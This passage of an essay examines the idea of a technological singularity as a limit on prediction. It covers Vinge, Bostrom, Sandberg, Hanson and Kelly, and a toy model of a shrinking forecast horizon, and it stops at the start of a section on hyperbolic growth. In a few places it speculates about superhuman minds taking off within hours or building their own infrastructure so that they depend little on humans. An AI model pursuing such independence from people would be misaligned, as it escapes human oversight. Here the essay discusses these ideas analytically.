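# The singularity as a limit on prediction, and the objection that forecasters extend only the trends they know

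## What did "the singularity" mean in the 1980s?

The technological singularity is a predicted point beyond which nobody can foresee technological change. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s. He expected people to create minds more intelligent than their own, and he thought human forecasts would stop working once those minds were doing the inventing. Other writers used the word for related ideas, such as very rapid progress in general, or the arrival of superior minds whether or not anyone could predict what followed. These different meanings have confused the debate ever since. Some critics doubt that such minds will come at all. Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, suggested in 1998 that the future seems unpredictable because forecasters watch the few trends that excite them and overlook the rest. Whether his objection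 applies to Vinge depends on what Vinge meant by the word.

### A place where a smooth model fails

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, though it is well behaved everywhere nearby. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. It grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes this sense of the word, in which the graph goes toward infinity and the equation's results no longer have physical meaning.

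A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x is a V, with a slope of −1 on the left arm and +1 on the right. At the tip, the function equals zero but has no slope. Vinge had this wider meaning in mind. Answering critics in 1998, he agreed that the name's greatest weakness was that it suggested something becoming infinite. He said he had liked it for the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) defined the mathematical term as "a place where some regularity property is lost" and added that nothing there need become infinite.

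The rest of the metaphor comes from physics. According to general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), all the mass of a black hole is squeezed into zero volume at its centre, where gravity becomes infinite. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer holds there. In 2005, Vinge explained the physical term as meaning that the rules change profoundly and that whatever lies beyond is less predictable than what came before. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, regretted that the name leads people to assume a literal mathematical infinity, which they then feel free to ignore as unphysical.

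The link between singular points and failed prediction goes back further. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", where an influence too small to take into account decides a large outcome. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire. Someone standing exactly on a watershed may descend into either of two valleys, and Maxwell wrote that prediction "becomes impossible" at such a point. He was concerned with tiny causes, not with the speed of change or anyone's intelligence.

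The earliest use of "singularity" for technology that Vinge knew of came from the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

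Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence of his own, though later writers often print it as a direct quotation from von Neumann. The sentence comes straight after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. It concerns the end of human affairs in their present form. Decades later, Vinge took the remark to mean that nobody could foresee what would follow, but Ulam did not write that.

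"Essential singularity" is also a technical term that both Ulam and von Neumann would have known. In the mathematics of complex numbers, it means a point near which a function takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception, however small the neighbourhood. You can therefore infer almost nothing about the function's value from knowing that you are close to the point. Ulam did not record whether von Neumann intended this as a comparison with an unforeseeable future or used "essential" simply to mean "fundamental".

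A page later, Ulam used the same branch of mathematics to describe how von Neumann forecast events. Von Neumann knew ancient history and the battlefields of the American Civil War in minute detail, and Ulam wrote that this knowledge shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation takes a function known only in a small region and works out what it must be further away. It can pass around a singularity but not through one. By Ulam's account, the method served von Neumann remarkably well for the politics that led to the Second World War and for the course of the war. It failed him afterwards, when he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of how events come about. This assessment is a friend's impression, since nobody tallied von Neumann's forecasts.

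Extrapolation is similar to analytic continuation but simpler. It means forecasting by continuing a measured trend into the future. A trend is a regular change in a quantity that people have measured repeatedly. If the number of cars in a city has grown by 3 per cent a year for twenty years, a planner who counts on ten more such years will expect about a third more cars. The planner assumes that whatever caused the growth will continue, which the arithmetic can't guarantee.

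### How a novelist ran out of future

Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, extrapolate from the technology of their own day and set stories in the futures that result. Vinge was one of them. Jayme Lynn Blaschke, introducing an interview with him in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, described him as a long-time professor of computer science at San Diego State University who had published fiction since 1965.

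Vinge dated the term to 1982. In a January 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he recalled being on a scientific panel in 1982 and seeing where his own and other people's ideas led. He thought that if anyone ever produced an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". He believed that was the first time he called this the "technological singularity".

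The panel was almost certainly at AAAI-82, the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) recalled discussing one version of the idea there, in which humanity and its machines together form a greater being. Someone in the audience replied that this had already happened, centuries ago.

Vinge first published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passages that Transpolitica reprints begin by describing "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future", not very far down the road. Vinge then asked why the universe seems so empty of other intelligent life. He allowed that nuclear war, plague or famine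 might explain it, but argued that nothing makes a species' future as unknowable as its own technical progress. Human intelligence took millions of years to evolve. He predicted that people would soon devise an equivalent advance in a fraction of that time, and that it would make little difference whether they did it in silicon or in DNA. History would then have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding".

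Vinge's comparison to a black hole is slightly inaccurate. An outside observer can't see inside a black hole because no light escapes from within its event horizon, and the singularity lies behind that boundary. Vinge wanted to convey both a place where the known rules fail and a barrier that blocks the view, and he used "singularity" for both. His column already contains much of the later confusion about whether the word names an event or the inability to see past it.

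Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, wrote that the singularity already haunted a number of writers in the genre because it made "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". If greater-than-human minds were only decades away, they would arrive long before starships, and a writer who extrapolated honestly from present technology would have to deal with them first. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, so that the world would remain intelligible. The war sets technology back, which leaves people as the most intelligent beings around. Vinge was therefore claiming that the future becomes unintelligible if progress continues, and he did not object to forecasts of a world in which it stops.

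Vinge avoided the difficulty in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a sequel to *The Peace War* (1984). The earlier book introduced a force field that suspends time inside it. In the sequel, people emerge from these fields in the remote future and find the rest of humanity gone. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the book implies that the singularity happened during the gap and took everyone else away. The characters know the world before the event and the empty planet after it, so Vinge never had to describe the event itself.

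Other authors found other ways around the problem, and the SF Encyclopedia lists several. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that became a novel in 1985, engineered cells transform the human race, but Bear kept some characters immune so that readers would have someone to follow. Another method is to raise an animal's intelligence only to a level the reader already knows. Vinge had done this in 1966 in "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee with human intelligence.

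All this is good evidence of a problem in storytelling, but weaker evidence about forecasting. A novelist has to decide what a character wants and how that character talks, which is almost by definition impossible when the character is far more intelligent than the novelist. A forecaster often needs to predict much less, perhaps only the price of electricity or the world's population in a given year. Someone could predict parts of the world of 2100 tolerably well even if writers were unable to portray it. Vinge discussed both difficulties without distinguishing between them.

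### Two causes under one name

By the end of the decade the word had a second meaning in print. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in April 1989, a character credits the term to Vinge, whose name is garbled as "Vernor and Vinge". The character says the Singularity comes when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the character attributes this only to the speed of change and does not mention a greater mind.

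The plot of Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction* fits that definition poorly. As Leveau-Vallier (2016) summarizes it, headbands, tiny robots in the body, rejuvenation and finally immortality enter the main character's life one at a time. Each worries her until she tries it. She keeps up because she takes the changes separately. If a singularity is change too fast to keep up with, whether it occurs depends on who is trying to keep up. That is harder to say of a singularity defined as meeting a superior intellect.

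The two senses imply different reasons why prediction should fail. In the pace explanation, change becomes too fast for people to follow, whereas in the greater-mind explanation, minds smarter than ours shape what happens, and people cannot anticipate those minds. Ulam's sentence about accelerating progress fits the pace explanation. Vinge recognized this in the 2001 interview, where he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own. Von Neumann had thought that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

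He had drawn the same line in the essay that fixed the idea for most later readers. He presented it in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored together with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. By superhuman intelligence he meant a mind of any kind that exceeds the best human minds, and he described four ways to get one:

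- computers that "wake up" and surpass people
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and machines so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Any one of the four would be enough. The essay also described a mechanism, which Vinge took from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

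Vinge defined the Singularity, now with a capital letter, as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He turned the stone wall of the *Omni* column into "an opaque wall across the future", and again reported that science-fiction writers had felt it first. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to humanity's successors.

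Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. That is close to what Stiegler's character calls the Singularity, but Vinge did not count it as one. If superhuman minds never came, he wrote, hardware would stop improving once engineers could no longer automate the design work, and the period would look in hindsight like a golden age and an end of progress.

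Vinge based his forecast largely on the progress of computer hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He extended that curve to date the singularity to some time between 2005 and 2030. He was therefore using extrapolation to find the point where extrapolation fails, an awkwardness that bears on everything Chislenko later said. This is not a contradiction, since a trend can be extended up to that point. But his confidence in the date rested on one trend, and on his judgement that it was the one to watch.

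### Three claims that come apart

Sandberg has observed that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses "singularity" in several senses. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", of greater-than-human intelligence driving it, and of models that stop working. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished these senses in 1998, in the same written exchange in which Chislenko raised his objection. For that exchange, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from about a dozen writers and scientists, and Vinge replied to each.

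Bostrom found that "the singularity" combined three distinct claims, which he called Verticality (progress becomes so fast that its curve is almost vertical), Superintelligence (someone creates minds greater than human ones) and Unpredictability (people cannot know what comes afterwards). He asked whether, if the first two came true but people could predict a fair amount about the world that followed, there would have been a singularity about which Vinge was partly mistaken, or no singularity at all. Bostrom thought the question was purely verbal, and worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

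Vinge's reply mostly settled the question. He wrote that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This definition no longer includes speed, but it keeps unpredictability in a milder form than in 1983, when he predicted that the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge acknowledged the difference. He thought the milder form very credible and still supported the stronger one on intuition.

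Sandberg, who also took part in the exchange, had sorted the meanings differently, into three types. In the Transcension, people change themselves, or upload their minds to computers, and become something unrecognisable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when an S-shaped curve of progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange to predict or understand. Vinge accepted the Wall as part of what he had meant.

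In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings in the literature and judged that most of them fell into three large groups much like Bostrom's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already described a similar set of schools of thought. He added that the modest versions of these schools support one another, but the strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends a curve of accelerating progress through the middle of the century to predict what will exist in each decade cannot also hold that prediction fails where the curve gets steep.

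| | Speed or shape of progress | A greater mind | Failure of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Inflexion Point | Transcension | Wall, or Prediction Horizon |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Accelerating Change | Intelligence Explosion | Event Horizon |
| Sandberg, 2009 | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence | Prediction horizon |

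The columns match only roughly, especially for the Inflexion Point, where progress is about to slow down. But the right-hand column is distinct from the others. A quantity that doubles every two years is changing very fast, yet it is easy to forecast for as long as the doubling lasts. A single odd invention can also upset every forecast in a period when progress as a whole is slow. In his 2009 definition of the prediction horizon, Sandberg deliberately leaves the cause open, saying that either rapid change or superhuman intelligence might make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience.

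"Prediction horizon" also has a more useful everyday meaning, which is how far ahead a given forecaster can predict with useful accuracy. An astronomer can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while a meteorologist can predict rain in a particular town a week or two ahead. Unlike a wall, which stops everyone at the same place, this kind of horizon depends on the forecaster, the question and how much error is acceptable, and it can lengthen as people learn.

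The listener at the 1982 conference who put the great change centuries in the past was thinking of something more like a horizon. The SF Encyclopedia reports a similar view, that a singularity of some kind has already happened, because life with the internet and mobile phones is beyond anything earlier versions of the same culture could have predicted. By that standard, most generations have lived after what some earlier generation would count as a singularity. Vinge needed something stronger, a point beyond which even the best-placed observers could not see, and in 1993 he suspected that the event would surprise even the researchers who set it off.

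## Why might fast change or a greater mind defeat prediction?

A forecast can fail because too much changes before the date it concerns, or because someone whom the forecaster can't second-guess decides what happens. Vinge and his critics argued about both, often in the same breath, but the premises are different. The pace explanation needs three:

1. Technical change is speeding up and will keep speeding up.
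2. A forecaster can see through only a certain amount of change, however few years that change takes.
3. Forecasting skill grows more slowly than the pace of change.

If all of these conditions hold, forecasters can predict fewer and fewer years ahead. Prediction fails entirely only if that period also becomes too short for anyone to use.

The greater-mind explanation has no premise about speed:

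1. People will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds, and not people, will decide most of what happens next.
3. A mind cannot foresee what a far more intelligent mind will do.

On these premises foresight fails once such minds take charge, whether they transform the world in a week or in a thousand years.

Either argument could be sound while the other fails. Suppose people never build anything smarter than themselves, but the number of well-equipped researchers doubles every decade, until discoveries arrive faster than anyone can read about them. Prediction might then fail because of the speed of change alone. Or suppose one superhuman machine governs the world and acts once a century, for reasons nobody can follow. Change would be slower than it is today, but people still couldn't predict what the machine would do next.

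In a 2008 interview with the technology writer David Orban, published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that without smarter-than-human beings, the incomprehensibly fast progress that von Neumann imagined probably wouldn't happen. This is a claim about what causes fast progress, so someone can reject it and still accept either the argument from fast change or the argument from a greater mind.

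### How quickly would the view shorten?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the pace explanation does and doesn't imply. One unit is the amount of change that happens in a year at today's rate, and a forecaster can foresee 20 units of change. If the rate stayed constant, she could see 20 years ahead. Now suppose the rate doubles every 10 years.

She already sees less than 20 years, because the years ahead of her will hold more change than this one. In year T the rate is 2^(T/10) units a year. Adding up the change over the following h years gives

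(10 / ln 2) × 2^(T/10) × (2^(h/10) − 1) units,

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Setting that equal to 20 and solving for h gives her prediction horizon:

h = 10 × log₂(1 + 1.386 / 2^(T/10)).

| Years from now | Rate of change, compared with today | Horizon in years | Furthest year she can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.3 | 24.3 |
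| 30 | 8 | 2.3 | 32.3 |
| 60 | 64 | 0.3 | 60.3 |

After a century, the forecaster can see about a week ahead, but her horizon never reaches zero. If her skill stays fixed, it would reach zero only if change followed a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date.

As the last two columns show, her view gets shorter, but its far edge keeps moving forward. The philosopher Max More, a leading advocate of using technology to overcome human limits, made this point to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a published dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He said that faster progress reduces how many years ahead people can see, while the horizon itself moves further out. More therefore split the "wall" into two versions, one with a fixed date and one that recedes. The pace explanation supports only the receding one.

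Hanson and Leitl argued over this in July 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. Hanson argued that knowledge of the future comes in degrees. People in 1998, he wrote, knew more about the year 2098 than people in 1898 had, and they would probably know more still in ten years. He saw "no cliff beyond which we know *nothing*". In his reply, *Re: The Singularity*, Leitl (1998) thought it dangerous to assume that anyone can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because the assumption creates the illusion that one can sensibly plan for that future. He preferred to build a "shrinking window of predictability" into his plans.

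In the model both of them are right. The window shrinks, and knowledge of any given year still improves as the year approaches, but the improvement comes later. If change continued at today's rate, the forecaster could begin to foresee year 30 in year 10, but if the rate doubles every decade, she has to wait until about year 27.

All this assumes that her skill stays the same. If the amount of change she can predict also doubles every 10 years, her horizon stays at 12.5 years. If that amount doubles every 20 years, then three decades from now she will still see almost six years ahead, instead of 2.3. So the argument depends on whether change grows faster than forecasting skill, and showing that requires measuring forecasters as well as technical progress.

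The weakest premise in the argument from fast change is that a forecaster can predict only a fixed amount of change. Some changes, such as a steady doubling, are much easier to predict than others. Fast change harms prediction most when each development depends on the one before, because errors accumulate.

The harm from a short horizon also depends on what people are planning. Seeing 2.3 years ahead is ample for a clothes shop but nearly useless to someone planning a power station that takes ten years to build. Laws and treaties are also slow to make, so a government could understand a problem and still run out of time to deal with it. The pace explanation has most force today in such cases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges ranging from drone swarms to the rights of digital beings, and links the difficulty of handling them to the faster change that an intelligence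 explosion would bring.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge argued for the greater-mind explanation mostly by comparison. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More, 2024) reprints the fullest version, from a 1997 interview by Natasha Vita-More. Vinge said that if you brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but if you did the same with a goldfish, it would remain "permanently clueless". Past technical progress has put people in Twain's position, but Vinge thought progress after the singularity would put them in the goldfish's. In an earlier Wired interview, *Singular Visionary*, he had said without qualification that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

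Hanson objected that the comparison ranks all minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand anything well above its own level. He thought the sciences of mind instead suggested a sharp division between general systems, which can express and work out an enormous range of things, and narrow ones, which cannot. People crossed that division when they acquired general language. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, so its failure is little evidence about a creature that can already reason about minds in the abstract. Hanson added that even computer programs that were stupid in most respects could take in almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. Groups can also manage what is too much for one person to understand, as teams already do when they run systems that no member understands completely.

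Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 exchange, put the same objection in terms of computing. A universal machine, in Alan Turing's sense, can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If people can work as universal machines, then a greater mind differs from a human one only as a faster computer with more memory differs from a slower one with less. Sullivan could find no reason beyond faith to believe in a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold.

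The universal-machine argument implies that people could eventually understand a superhuman plan, but a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. Suppose a person would need 400 years to work through such a plan with pencil and paper. The plan is comprehensible in principle, but the person would finish about four centuries too late to predict its outcome.

Vinge's comparison has a similar gap. Twain understands 1997 because someone who lives there explains it to him, but nobody supposes he could have foreseen it from Connecticut in 1900. So even in the case Vinge offered as the easy one, a person can understand a future he couldn't have predicted. A club chess player can likewise follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move after the game without having had any chance of guessing it. Hanson's reply seriously weakens the claim that superhuman minds must be incomprehensible. It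 does much less to weaken the claim that people will fail to predict them, because that claim doesn't require a gap as wide as the one between goldfish and humans.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, accepted the unflattering comparison and used insects to explore what followed from it. An insect probably has no understanding in the human sense, so its failure to understand people proves nothing. Finney asked instead whether the model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works when people are around, and he thought that it often does. A butterfly flees from large animals, including humans, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, its instinct is right about the point that matters for its survival. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without understanding anything about human society. People might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions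 about beings whose inner lives they could never imagine.

This is the better reply, because it is about prediction, and about the parts of the future that matter to whoever is predicting. But natural selection fitted Finney's insects to their surroundings over many generations, and the ones we can point to are the ones that survived. They also didn't forecast anything before the first humans arrived. A moth's instincts may serve it well against bats and still send it circling a street lamp, which nothing in its ancestry prepared it for. Human beings facing a superhuman mind would want to know in advance which of their expectations would fail in the same way, and Finney's argument doesn't give them a way to find out. It does refute "completely unknowable", because some of those expectations could be right.

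### Vinge's retreat

Vinge told Hanson that he had no conclusive answer to him. In his replies, Vinge noted that earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, while the contributors of 1998 accepted that more easily and attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He responded with the weaker claim that such minds would be "qualitatively less understandable".

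Over the previous five or ten years, he had begun to find a level-headed view plausible because he had come to imagine a superhuman being whose conscious part was no greater than a person's. Most of what goes on in a human head is already unconscious. A greater being might have a vastly larger unconscious, which would sort and correlate huge amounts of information, and a conscious decision-maker of roughly human depth. To us, it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its hunches would be beyond us, but we might understand its wishes and decisions well enough.

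Hanson took this as a concession on the main point, writing on 7 September 1998 that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he didn't literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked to use the word. Nine days later, Hanson had lost patience. He now thought that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would neither elaborate on nor defend his views about how soon and how fast this would happen.

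Hanson had some reason to be annoyed, because the claim that future progress will be *less* understandable than past progress is almost impossible to refute. Even a slight difference would make it true, and much forecasting could still succeed. The strong claim, that the world after the singularity is unknowable, is more definite, and Vinge never altogether gave it up. After he retired from teaching, he told Blaschke that this world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". His 2005 slides returned to the weaker "intrinsically less knowable/predictable". In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and repeated his goldfish analogy. He still supported the strong claim only with an analogy and an intuition.

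Vinge had practical reasons to speculate about the future, whether or not he thought it could be known. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain date, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman beings, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, this speculation would be a matter of life and death.

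### Would greater minds bring speed with them?

Vinge expected a superhuman mind to speed everything up. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, which is several orders of magnitude faster, and they are now building devices that run such trials faster than a brain can. A mind made of those devices, he reasoned, should outpace people roughly as people outpace evolution. In conversation with Orban, he raised the possibility of a "hard take-off" lasting about a hundred hours, which he found frightening but did not predict. As slight support, he cited the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he recalled had reached every computer it could within about 20 minutes of its release.

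A worm copies itself but doesn't invent anything, so the example supports only the claim that things can spread fast. Hanson criticized the main argument, which he took to be that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. If economic growth is the measure of progress, history fits that badly. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years to about 1900, while human brains ran no faster. In the following century, computers became vastly faster and growth hardly changed. Finney replied that the world's computers might still be too few to matter beside the world's brains, and that this would change if computers came to dominate the total. Hanson granted the possibility, but he calculated that it might mean an economy doubling every two years or so. That would be extremely fast by the standards of ordinary economics, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for what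 Vinge had in mind.

More objected in 1998 that a superintelligence couldn't act alone. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself, and it would have to build things and wait for results. Companies had used computers for decades, he noted, but productivity gains had appeared only in the few years before he wrote, once firms reorganized their work around the machines. He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference to the world's pace, and that many would make a large but continuous difference, which he called a "Surge" rather than a "Singularity."

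Slow partners can hold back superhuman minds only as long as those minds need them. Vinge, replying to another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, thought it plausible that such minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people who stayed behind. The example of business computers is also less reassuring than it seems, because a superhuman mind could presumably reorganize a company, which the computers of that period could not do.

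More kept to his idea of a surge for decades. In 2025 he published two essays on the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*: "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. In the discussion of the series, a reader doubted that change was accelerating at all, writing that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. The respondent, apparently More, agreed that growth showed no trend towards acceleration and that AI had not yet produced one, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, which figures for earlier decades can't rule out.

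In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that intelligence alone makes discoveries, which he calls "thinkism". He imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything already published and thinking hard about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and the processes in a cell take time however intelligent the researchers are. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than the processes they model, but researchers have to test them against the real processes, which they can't speed up in the same way.

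The point is strong for biology and medicine. It is weak for mathematics and much of computer science, where results don't require physical experiments, and those are the fields in which a machine would work on improving machines. Even there, each round of improvement takes some time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this limit in mathematical form: growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the forecast of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

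Even if all these objections succeed and superhuman minds arrive gradually, in a world that changes at a tolerable pace, the greater-mind explanation still stands. In the 2002 dialogue, More defended a surge with no infinite or instantaneous change, but he still expected the resulting condition to be largely, if not completely, incomprehensible to people as they are now. Kelly's essay ends in much the same place. The wonders people expected from the machine fail to appear on schedule, and benefits nobody had anticipated come instead. Kelly meant to calm his readers about speed, and perhaps he should, but the forecasters in his slow future are still wrong about what happens.

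### It depends on who is looking

Change can be unpredictable for some people and not for others. Sullivan thought that much of the singularity's strangeness came from imagining oneself standing still while everything else moved. His examples included a chimpanzee whose kind early humans are driving extinct, isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society, and a person who feels swamped by the twentieth century. Change bewilders all of them, but other people make the changes, or follow them eagerly, and revise their picture of the world as they go. A true singularity would have to leave even these people unable to follow events as they happened, which Sullivan found "unsupported and implausible".

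Vinge had heard something like this at the 1982 conference, where the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec thought the transition would be smooth for a participant. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, as Vinge recalled it to Orban. Vinge partly agreed, saying that if people become smarter on the way there, the unintelligibility of superhuman minds may turn out to be moot. Kurzweil went further, telling More that at any time someone will be able to understand the changes under way, although that someone may be a superintelligence.

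During the 1998 discussion several people, including Chislenko, wanted to replace "singularity" with "horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does. Vinge conceded that "horizon" would be the right word for a person who became greater than human, but he kept "singularity". He thought "horizon" sounded too much like past technical changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. It also assumes that the observer remains the same person throughout. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, and one could call this merely enhancing the embryo, but Vinge didn't think that described what had happened. If keeping up with the change alters a person that much, it is little help to tell someone alive now that the altered person will understand it.

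Kelly, by contrast, argues that a singularity would feel smooth to the people living through it and become visible only afterward. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he retells a friend's story about cavemen round a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking. The others have no idea what he means. Language changed everything, Kelly argues, but the people who acquired it noticed no break. If he is right, the fact that people feel no rupture is poor evidence that no singularity is under way, though it is not evidence that one is.

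Sullivan's argument is persuasive about keeping up, which means understanding events as they happen, but a forecaster has to anticipate them. In the model, the people who stand still have a fixed skill, and their horizon shrinks to 2.3 years and then to weeks. The people who move have a growing skill, and their horizon holds if that skill grows fast enough. Sullivan gave good reasons to think that engaged people understand more than bystanders do, but none to think that their foresight keeps pace with the changes they are making.

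Neither he nor Moravec dealt with the problem that, as forecasters grow more intelligent, so do the other people and machines whose decisions they are trying to predict. A chess player who improves every year doesn't find it any easier to guess the moves of opponents who improve just as much.

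## Do growth curves contain a point where prediction has to stop?

People often picture the singularity as the point on a chart where a rising curve turns vertical. If a curve has such a point, anyone can calculate its date without arguing about greater-than-human minds. Some curves do have one, but the exponential, which most writers on technology draw, does not.

### The wall that moves with the viewer

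Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in every unit of time. The formula is

x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt),

where x₀ is the starting amount, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time, (ln 2)/r, never changes. At any date you care to name, x is an ordinary finite number, so the curve is never vertical.

No moment on an exponential curve is special. A quantity growing at a constant rate r grows by the same factor, e^(rs), over any period of s years. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and a chart of the past thirty years is just tall enough to fit the latest value. Ten years before the right-hand edge, the curve is at one thirty-second of the chart's height, so it looks almost flat up to that point and then rises steeply. If the growth continues at the same rate, a thirty-year chart drawn a decade from now, with a taller scale, will look exactly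 the same, and the part that looks steep today will lie near the bottom.

Kelly's essay in The Technium argues that the steep part of an exponential will always seem to be happening just about now, and it calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". Philip Winston illustrated the argument for him with a set of charts. In the first, progress turns vertical thirty years out. Winston then extended the same curve by ten years, and by ten more. Each time, the old vertical stretch became part of the flat section, and a new one appeared at the end.

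In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that information technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. This is open to the objection that an exponential has no knee, since where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. But in the same passage he granted that growth rates would stay finite, and said only that the changes would *appear* to rupture history, at least to people with unenhanced brains. In his reply to Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are not infinite but it is hard to see in from outside. That is a claim about observers, and no growth curve can establish it. It needs something like the model of a shrinking horizon, in which exponential change reduces how far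 ahead people can predict, but never to zero.

Kelly's argument doesn't rule out a special date, though. When he returned to the subject in his newsletter in 2026, a reader objected that abrupt transitions have little to do with the rate of change. The rules can shift suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, as when water on a steady flame warms evenly but boils at a definite moment. Kelly agreed that he had treated two ideas as one, the transition and the explosive growth that was supposed to cause it. He said a transition could come any day.

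An exponential curve can give a date if someone supplies a threshold from elsewhere, as Vinge and Kurzweil both did when they asked when computers would match the human brain. The curve then converts a guess about the threshold into a year, and even a large error in the guess shifts the year fairly little. If computing power doubles every two years and the estimate of what a brain does is a thousand times too low, the date is only about twenty years too early. But any reason to think the date matters has to come from the threshold.

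### A curve with a date in it

Hyperbolic growth is different, because its percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case,

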